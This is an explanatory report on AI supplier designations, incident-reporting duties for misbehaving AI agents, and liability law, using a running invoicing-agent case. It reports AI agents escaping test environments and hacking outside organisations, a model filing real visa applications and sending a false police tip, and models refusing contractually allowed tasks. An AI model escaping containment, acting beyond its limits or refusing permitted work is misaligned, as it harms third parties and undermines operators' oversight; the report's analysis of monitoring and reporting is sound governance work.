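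Section 889 comes closest to what Hegseth announced on 27 February. A company that uses Huawei equipment as an essential part of its own systems generally may not hold a federal contract, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the government's work. Congress had to pass a law to impose a rule this broad, and contractors had two years before it applied. The rule restricts which equipment a contractor uses but does not forbid all trade with Huawei. Hegseth's order was therefore broader than the strictest of these laws, and it took effect at once.

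AI models are harder to exclude than telephone equipment. Anyone can download some of DeepSeek's models, modify them and build them into a product with another name, so a government that bans the company may not know where its models are in use. The G7 helps by asking suppliers, in its list of elements for AI products, to name the models that a model came from. Some bans are easier to follow because they are narrow. In February 2025, Australia told its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices but left private citizens free to use them.

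The EU has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In 2020, it agreed on recommendations for securing 5G networks, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers, but member states followed them unevenly. The Commission's January proposal would make such restrictions binding. The EU would first identify countries that pose a cybersecurity concern, then the suppliers those countries might control. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove the listed suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks. Parliament and the member states must agree on the proposal before it becomes law.

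Under the EU's approach, a dispute over terms of use would probably not be enough to exclude a supplier, because the process starts with the supplier's country. That makes the decision more predictable for companies, but a careful supplier from a listed country could lose its market for reasons it cannot change, while a careless one from elsewhere would not be affected.

### Does the label fit a dispute over terms of use?

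The government's case is strongest when judged by the effect on the user. A soldier whose software refuses a lawful order is no better off if the developer acted openly and from principle. Training can also make a model refuse a task that the contract allows, and nobody can inspect a model to find every such refusal in advance. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

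But that argument applies to every large AI model, as the government conceded in California. There was little evidence about Claude in particular. The main example of refused tasks in Lin's judgment came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it, and the two courts disagreed about how closely judges should examine such a claim.

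The history of the 2018 Act also counts against the Pentagon's use of it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own statements describe different threats. But Congress wrote "any person" eight years after it had written "an adversary", and the majority had good reason to give that change some meaning. It could have done so with a narrower reading, for example one that covers an American employee who plants malicious code for money.

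A simple test for the label is whether the buyer could have found the problem by reading the contract. Nobody can find a hidden backdoor that way, so the buyer needs the power to act quickly and on incomplete evidence. The label therefore fits the altered invoicing tool well. It fits the dispute over Claude poorly, because Anthropic's two prohibitions were in its terms from the start and the Pentagon could have refused them and bought from someone else.

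The Pentagon's best answer is that refusing to buy Claude would not have kept it out of other contractors' products. Lin replied that ordinary rules already deal with risky subcontractors, but the rule she cited applies only to companies that the government has suspended, debarred or otherwise excluded, and it exempts off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon could have filled much of that gap by writing a ban on Claude into its contracts, which is how the chief information officer carried out the exclusion anyway. It could have reached subcontractors this way without calling the company a threat to national security.

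A buyer outside the military should therefore read the reasons for a designation before acting on it. A hospital that learns of the Kaspersky ban has reason to worry, because the software could read its patients' files too. The hospital learns very little from the designation of Anthropic, which concerned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because it doesn't plan to use AI for either.

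## Reporting an incident that involves an AI agent

A hospital may have good reason to ignore the designation of Anthropic, but it still needs to hear quickly if an agent leaks its patients' files. US agencies published voluntary advice on such incidents in October 2026. EU law sets binding reporting deadlines, some as short as 24 hours, but several of its duties apply only when an attacker or personal data is involved, so they don't cover harm that an agent causes without either.

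### The US practices for rogue agents

In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. News reports often call these models "rogue AI agents". NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits.

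Those limits can be "explicit or implicit", so an action may count even if the operator never wrote the rule down. It may also count even if nobody outside the organisation notices it. The agencies separately define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". A reader who relies on this description could count the results of a prompt injection as a control incident, but the agencies' definition excludes them.

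The ten practices fall into five stages:

1. **Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** The organisation limits what an agent can reach and builds a way to stop it quickly. It also sets criteria for how severe an incident is, rehearses its response, and opens a channel through which outsiders can report a problem.
2. **Detect (3 and 4).** It monitors agents for unexpected activity and checks that the monitoring works. Johnson notes that the agencies warn against leaving this job entirely to other AI systems.
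3. **Respond (5 and 6).** It preserves evidence, works out what the agent did, and shuts down the unwanted activity.
4. **Recover (7).** It verifies and strengthens containment before the agent resumes work. Executives should take part in that decision once they know the risks.
5. **Report (8, 9 and 10).** It coordinates with affected parties, notifies the government and shares information publicly.

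The order of the list is a poor guide to timing. If a firm's agent is still sending out records, the firm should stop it before analysing the evidence, and warn the people affected before recovery is complete. The agencies allow for this, since they want organisations to consult the practices throughout an incident.

The agencies write mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but add that the practices "may also apply" to those that deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA encourages every organisation that uses the technology to adopt them. The invoicing firm can use the reporting stage without building a laboratory's test controls.

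Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that voluntary reports can go to all three agencies. Hoefer also reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic, in charge of designing a process. But Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so the task force's demand may not be a statutory duty.

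### What the practices offer victims

In an opinion piece published on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes argues that the agencies' playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells detection and response services to potential victims, and so has a commercial interest in the complaint.

The complaint is still largely fair. Only one of the ten practices is mainly about affected parties, and the agencies address it to the organisation whose agent caused the harm. The inbound reporting channel helps victims only if they know whose agent was responsible, and an agent that breaks in after a failed laboratory test may look much like any other intruder. Victims can use ordinary advice on responding to attacks, but they also need the developer to notify them promptly.

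Developers have been slow to report incidents. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government. Fischer and Presta report that it then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

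An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have helped Australia a great deal but Philadelphia very little, because most of the delay in Philadelphia came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, and only better monitoring can shorten that part of the delay.

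### The legal duties

The table shows the main reporting laws as of early December 2026. Where it gives both an amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, the higher figure is generally the limit.

| Law and status | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act; reporting since 11 September 2026 | An actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | The manufacturer | The national incident-response team and ENISA, through one platform | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Up to €15 million or 2.5% |
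| NIS2, the EU directive on network security; national laws due since October 2024 | A significant incident affecting a service | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | The national response team or authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% for "essential" organisations, €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones |
| GDPR; in force | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The company that decides how the data is used | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority | Up to €10 million or 2% |
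| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; duty since August 2025 | A serious incident | Developers of the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; originally due August 2026 | A serious incident | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Set by member states |
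| US CIRCIA; not in force | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | Covered critical infrastructure organisations | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | A subpoena, then court action |
| US securities disclosure; since December 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Most US listed companies | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a public filing | Four business days after that judgement | SEC enforcement; no fixed amount |
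| California's SB 53; since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Essentially the same | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

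The Cyber Resilience Act is the most important new law for a company that sells software. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, and must also tell affected users. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident is "severe" if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, or if it has put, or could put, malicious code into a product or a user's systems. Unlike the Act's security requirements, the reporting duty covers all products already on the market.

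NIS2 applies to organisations that provide services, including cloud providers, and a company that hosts business software can count as a cloud provider. Many software companies wrongly assume that it covers only power stations and hospitals. NIS2 is a directive, which takes effect through national laws, so a company has to check the law of the country that regulates it.

Under the AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face, but Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to. The European Commission has clarified in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Signatories to a voluntary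 code of practice for general-purpose models have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027, so the start date needs checking for each system. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but an invoicing agent is unlikely to be.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is not yet in force, though people often assume it is. Congress passed it in 2022, and CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The 2024 proposal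 would have covered companies that knowingly supply software to the federal government, including the invoicing firm. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, so the final rule may leave the firm out.

The state laws target catastrophes. In California, for instance, losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline from the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta say that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition these states share.

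### The running case from Monday at 09:00

Suppose some of the invoicing firm's EU customers install its agent on their own machines, while others use a version the firm hosts. The firm learns on Monday at 09:00 that someone has used the altered tool to read customer records. The times of the firm's actions below are invented.

| Time | What happens | What it means for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The firm learns of the theft | The Cyber Resilience Act's clock starts for the installed version. The NIS2 clock starts for the hosted version if the firm is large enough |
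| 09:20 | Staff disable the tool and save the logs where nobody can alter them | No clock stops, even if the leak does |
| 10:00 | One hour has passed | A report is due if the firm runs a FedRAMP-certified service |
| 12:00 | The firm warns its EU customers and the US agency | Each EU customer's 72-hour GDPR clock starts if personal data was involved. The agency checks whether it must report to CISA |
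| 17:00 | Logs show that the tool copied the records itself | No new clock starts, but the firm can now describe the cause |
| Tuesday 09:00 | 24 hours have passed | Early warnings are due under the Cyber Resilience Act and, if it applies, NIS2 |
| Thursday 09:00 | 72 hours have passed | Fuller notifications are due under the same laws |
| Thursday 12:00 | 72 hours have passed since the firm's warning | The EU customers' GDPR reports are due |
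| One month after the fuller notification | The investigation should be well advanced | Final reports are due under both laws |

The firm does not have to know who altered the update before it sends the early warning. Malicious code in the product is enough to make the incident severe. If the firm also reports an exploited vulnerability, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report on the vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. A small firm cannot be fined under the Act for missing the 24-hour deadline, though it still has to send the warning.

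Under the GDPR, the firm must instead tell its customers without undue delay, because it handles the records on their behalf. Each customer then decides whether to report. If the firm waited until Wednesday to warn them, their 72 hours would generally start on Wednesday, but the firm would have breached its own duty. If the firm also lost data that it controls itself, such as its customers' login details, it would have its own GDPR deadline on Thursday at 09:00.

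The US agency has less time to report. CISA's guidelines give a civilian agency one hour after its security team identifies an incident. An agency that hears from the firm at noon could have a report due early that afternoon, so the firm should call the agency's security team and not only email the contract manager.

Several clocks do not start on Monday:

- **CIRCIA:** the rule is not in force. Under the planned rule, a covered company would have 72 hours from when it reasonably believed the incident had occurred.
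- **The AI Act:** the firm did not develop the underlying model, its agent is probably not high-risk, and the theft has caused none of the listed harms as far as anyone knows.
- **The state AI laws:** the firm is not a frontier developer.
- **Securities disclosure:** if the firm is listed in the US, its four business days begin only when it judges the incident material. If it decides this on Wednesday, the filing is due the following Tuesday. It may not put off the decision unreasonably.

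It is unclear at 09:00 whether the GDPR or NIS2 applies. The GDPR might not apply if the records contain only company names and amounts, but invoices often include people's names and bank details. The firm may also be too small for NIS2, which generally covers cloud providers with at least 50 employees, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million. The firm should settle questions like these before an incident, because the answers don't depend on what the attacker did.

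The toolmaker may also have to report. If it sells the tool in the EU, its own 24-hour reporting deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act runs from when it learns of the incident, perhaps through a call from the invoicing firm. If a volunteer publishes the tool for free, without any commercial activity, the Act's duties for manufacturers do not apply, so the firm may be the only party that reports anything.

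### One event, several categories

The same facts can count as a vulnerability, a personal data breach, an AI incident or none of these, and each category has a different recipient for the report. The table changes one fact at a time. In the second row, the agent emails records to the wrong supplier without being attacked. In the third, it pays an invoice that nobody approved.

| What happens | Vulnerability? | Personal data breach? | Control incident under the US practices? | Who must hear of it by law? |
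|---|---|---|---|---|
| An altered tool steals records | Possibly; the tool might get a CVE record | Yes, if they include personal data | No, because an adversary directed it | Customers, and several EU authorities |
| The agent emails records to the wrong supplier | Only if the software failed to enforce a limit | Yes, if they include personal data | Yes, if the action is significant and breaks a limit | Customers, then probably the data protection authority; perhaps others |
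| The agent makes an unapproved payment | Only if the software failed to enforce a limit | Probably not | Yes, if it is significant | Possibly nobody outside the contract |

The GDPR covers the second case because its definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure. Whether NIS2 covers it is less certain. For cloud providers, an EU regulation counts a loss of confidentiality as significant if someone appears to have caused it maliciously. If no attacker is suspected, the loss generally has to affect more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million, whichever is smaller, unless the incident meets another test, such as a large financial loss. Under NIS2, the firm would therefore report a small theft but might not report an equally small leak by its own agent.

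The Cyber Resilience Act is also hard to apply to the second case. An agent's mistake is not an exploited vulnerability, because no malicious actor used it. It might be a severe incident, since that definition concerns the product's ability to protect data and does not mention an attacker. A manufacturer could argue that the product's security worked and that the agent made a bad decision with access it was supposed to have. Until regulators settle the question, sending an early warning is easier than defending a decision not to send one.

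Almost no reporting rule covers the third case, the unapproved payment, because no data escaped and nobody broke in. This is true even though the payment may cost a customer more than a small leak of names would. If the loss is very large, a listed company might have to disclose it to investors. The SEC has said that an accident can be a cybersecurity incident, but only if it endangers information or the systems that hold it.

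The visa applications filed during Anthropic's testing fell into the same gap. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. This looks like a control incident, but it was not a data breach or a conventional intrusion, and Anthropic itself reported it to the government. The gym-booking incident would be similar under these rules. One person lost a place on a waiting list, which matters to that person but is far below any threshold in the AI Act.

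Even a company that wants to report such an event may struggle to fill in the form. In its revised questionnaire, published on 9 November, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. For an agent that acted on its own, "insider threat" comes closest, since the agent had legitimate access. But if companies choose that label, analysts will later have trouble distinguishing incidents caused by agents from those caused by dishonest employees.

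### Too many reports and too few

By contrast, a utility hit by an ordinary cyberattack may have to report it to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). The invoicing firm faces a similar problem in Europe. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies file several kinds of report through a single portal and extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours. Unless that becomes law, a company should prepare one factual timeline and adapt it for each recipient.

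A single portal would not help with events that no law covers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that agents and open models, which anyone can download and run, also need independent incident reporting. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Laws that apply only to frontier developers would not cover such an attack, or most mistakes by ordinary business agents, whose operators did not train the model.

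NIST plans to update its incident-response guidance for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. While these remain unclear, if the invoicing firm's agent makes an unapproved payment, the model's developer, the firm and the customer may each assume that another of them will report it.

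A drawback of wider duties, Hoefer points out, is that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when, so companies may write as little as they can. Information that a company gives CISA voluntarily can qualify for protection from disclosure, and under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability. Neither protection stops someone from using other evidence of the same mistake.

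Near-misses are probably the best kind of incident to extend reporting to without adding a new penalty. An agent's failed attempt to make an unapproved payment reveals the same weakness as a successful one, but nobody loses money. The US practices and both EU security laws already let companies report near-misses voluntarily.

A customer can close the gap without waiting for legislators by adding a contract term that requires the supplier to report any significant action an agent takes outside its instructions, whether or not anyone attacked it or any data escaped. A first notice within 24 hours of discovery would match the shortest EU deadlines, and the supplier could explain the cause later. The invoicing firm would need the same promise from the companies that host its model and tools, since they may notice the problem first.

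## Working out whether official recognition changes liability

A supplier that promises to report a security incident within 24 hours and doesn't has broken its contract, regardless of what any agency has published. Someone outside the contract, such as a person whose bank details an attacker took from an invoice, needs another basis for a claim. An official warning can help that person show that a company was careless, but it rarely creates a legal duty of care.

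### Where a warning enters a negligence claim

Negligence law makes people and companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The details differ between countries and US states, but a claimant generally has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant care. Courts find duties in statutes, earlier cases and the relationship between the parties. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer that stores staff data on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. A government warning does not create such a relationship.
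2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have. Warnings matter most here, because they can make a danger foreseeable and show which precautions were available.
3. Causation: the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. A company that ignored advice on passwords is not liable on that ground if the attacker never needed one.
4. Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates. Many courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, especially between companies that could have settled the matter by contract.

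In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed breach as an inequality. Omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking tool updates costs the invoicing firm €4,000 a year and would prevent a theft costing €500,000. If the firm could reasonably put the yearly chance of a theft at 0.5%, the expected loss is €2,500, which is less than the checks cost, so skipping them is not careless. If published warnings should have led it to estimate 2%, the expected loss is €10,000 and skipping the checks is careless. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but a warning still affects their reasoning by raising P.

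A company cannot avoid liability by not reading warnings. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most owners at the time did not supply radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Both sides in a liability case could quote the joint guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly", so an operator will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour. But they also say that compromised third-party components "can be very difficult to detect", which helps a firm that checked a tool and missed the hidden code. The agencies' disclaimer protects them from claims but does not stop an expert witness from citing the guidance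 as evidence of reasonable care.

### Cases in which official guidance counted

Courts and regulators have used security guidance in this way for years, though not yet in a decided case about AI agents. The US cases below involve the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

| Case | Guidance or warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), on three breaches at a hotel group | The FTC's own guidebook for businesses | An appeals court let the case proceed. It held that Wyndham had fair notice, partly because the guidebook advised against many of the practices at issue. Wyndham settled a few months later |
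| *FTC v. D-Link* (2017–2019), on routers and cameras | OWASP's ranking of common flaws | The judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had alleged no actual harm to consumers. D-Link later settled the deception claims and agreed to a security programme |
| Equifax (2019), on the theft of 147 million people's data | A US government alert about one flaw in the program Apache Struts | Equifax settled with the FTC and other authorities for at least $575 million |
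| Cathay Pacific (2020), on the theft of passengers' data | The UK NCSC's Cyber Essentials | The UK's data protection regulator fined the airline £500,000 and said it had failed four of the five basic requirements |

The Equifax alert was the most damaging of these documents because it was the most specific. It named a product and a fix two months before the attackers got in, and the company failed to patch the affected system. A federal judge in Georgia let consumers' negligence claims go ahead. The joint guidance, by contrast, is long and sets no deadlines, so a claimant would have to show why a reasonable firm would have adopted the measure that the defendant had not. A KEV listing for a tool the defendant uses would be closer to the Equifax alert.

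All three FTC cases in the table ended in settlements, which set no precedent, but the appeals court's earlier ruling in *Wyndham* is precedent. The FTC lost *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), in which an appeals court cancelled an order that told a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. Regulators may therefore want to cite detailed guidance to make their orders more specific.

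### False claims by government contractors

A contractor violates the False Claims Act by knowingly making a false claim for government money, so carelessness alone is not enough. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share.

Guidance gains legal force here when a contractor promises to follow it. The defence contractor MORSECORP had agreed to meet NIST's security requirements for sensitive government information, and it reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, but the company corrected its report only after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in March 2025. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented the security of its software to federal customers. The Justice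 Department argued that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred.

If the invoicing firm told its US customer that a person reviewed every tool update, and nobody did, the theft might lead to a false-claims case. If the firm did the reviews but missed the hidden code, it would have made no false statement.

### State laws that reward a recognised framework

Some American states give companies a defence for following a recognised security framework. Ohio passed the best-known law of this kind in 2018. A business sued over a data breach can defend itself by proving that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 or the ISO 27000 standards. When the issuing body revises a framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version. Utah has a similar law, while Connecticut only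 shields such companies from punitive damages. Texas also shields businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages, and has lighter requirements for the smallest.

These laws cover some incidents involving AI agents because they depend on what happened to the data, not the technology involved. In the running case, an attacker took customer records, so a company with a conforming programme could probably use the Ohio defence against a negligence claim brought there. It could not use the defence if its agent made an unapproved payment, because that is not a data breach. It is unclear whether the defence would apply if an agent emailed records to the wrong supplier, because Ohio's definition of a breach requires both unauthorised access to and acquisition of data.

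The joint guidance is not on Ohio's list, so following it alone does not give a company a defence. The company can still include the guidance's advice on agents in a programme built on SP 800-53, and should, because a programme that does not cover the company's agents might not count as reasonable.

Texas also has an AI law, in force since January 2026. It gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially following NIST's framework for AI risks. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which mainly prohibits intentional misuse, so the defence does not help against a customer's negligence claim.

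### Blaming the agent

Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was careless.

The first prominent test case concerns the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 29 September, a legal non-profit called LASST sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST seeks court orders, not damages, and has to prove that it was itself injured. LASST says it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief people about the incident. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

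California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI on 16 November (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and accuses it of misleading the public about safety. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and pay penalties linked to what it earned from high-risk parts of its business. OpenAI replied that other large AI companies had faced similar problems and that the state had singled it out.

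Neither suit depends on an official threat category. LASST alleges that OpenAI already knew its agents were misbehaving, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. What a company knew about its own agents is stronger evidence of foreseeability than a general government warning, so a large developer's internal logs may matter more than anything NIST publishes. A small firm that has never had an incident is more exposed to the argument that it should have read the warnings.

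### Software under the EU's new product liability law

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. The Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It can therefore cover a hosted agent that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

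The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the cutoff as 9 December, but a correction to the directive, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026), moved it a day earlier, so products placed on the market on the 9th are covered. Older products stay under the old rules, but a software update that substantially modifies one can bring it under the new rules.

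A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The final text published by the Council of the EU explains how this applies to software:

- A security vulnerability can be a defect, for example if the product fails a cybersecurity requirement relevant to safety.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
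- A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a notice that "the agent may make mistakes" is not enough.
- Courts should consider official interventions such as recalls, but an intervention does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective.

As long as the manufacturer controls the software, it can also be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a security update the product needed. Issuing an update does not prove that the previous version was defective, so companies need not delay repairs for fear that a court will treat them as an admission.

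The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and should presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It should also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely.

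The difference between advice and law matters most under the presumption for mandatory requirements. Breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements could trigger the presumption once they apply in December 2027, but ignoring the joint guidance does not. A missing log can also trigger it, but only if the law requires the product to keep one.

The Directive covers a much narrower range of losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Property used solely for business is excluded. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. A leak of invoices therefore does not, on its own, support a claim under the Directive, because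 the thief copied the data without destroying it.

### National laws and a missing second directive

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and not every country was ready. On 4 March, Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, held the first reading of a bill to replace the country's 1989 act, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the new law applies from 9 December. In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

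A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. An Austrian claimant may therefore have to use the old law until the new one passes, although courts must interpret national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. A firm that sells across the EU should plan for the new rules anyway, because its German customers already have them.

The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims the product rules do not cover, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. EU lawmakers are now split over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Until they agree, a business that loses money because of another company's agent has to rely on contract or national negligence law.

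### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is also examining whether the AI Act covers agents that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations in the summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

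As of 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January.

The companies' best legal argument is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape does not fit it well. The Commission has a better reply in the Act's rules for the most powerful models, which require developers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure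 of risk assessment during internal research.

Neither reading is clearly wrong, but each has a problem. Under the companies' reading, the Act would not cover a model that harms outsiders before its release, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to manage development risks. Under the Commission's reading, the exclusion would have little effect for the largest developers. Any fine would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would still need to bring its own claim for compensation.

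### Who is responsible for the altered tool

By Monday evening, the invoicing firm knew that the altered tool itself had copied the records. The table shows how a court might divide responsibility, depending on facts the firm still has to establish.

| Party | What it controlled | What would count against it | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | How it built, protected and released the update | Weak protection of its release process, or a slow warning to users | A skilled intruder got past reasonable precautions |
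| Agent seller (the firm) | Which tools the agent used, what they could read and where they could send data | Accepting updates automatically, or giving the tool every customer's records | It tested the update, and the hidden code was hard to detect |
| Customer | Which records it supplied and which settings it chose | Supplying records the agent did not need, or switching off a safeguard | It followed the firm's instructions |

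The firm's weakest point is probably the tool's access to the internet. The filter on outside addresses that NSA recommended in May could have stopped the copying. The firm's failure to use it satisfies causation as well as foreseeability, so it gives a claimant a better argument than a general complaint that the firm ignored government advice. If the tool had instead made the agent send the records through an approved email service, the filter would not have helped, and the claimant would need to rely on a different omission.

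If one of the toolmaker's employees altered the update, the toolmaker might still not be liable for that person's act. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who leaked the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues out of a personal grudge. A claimant could argue instead that the toolmaker itself was careless, for example by letting one person release code without a second check.

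People whose bank details leaked could claim under the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's highest court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. It also held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation responsible for the data must prove its security was appropriate. A customer sued under the GDPR can therefore support its defence by showing which official recommendations it followed and why it left others out.

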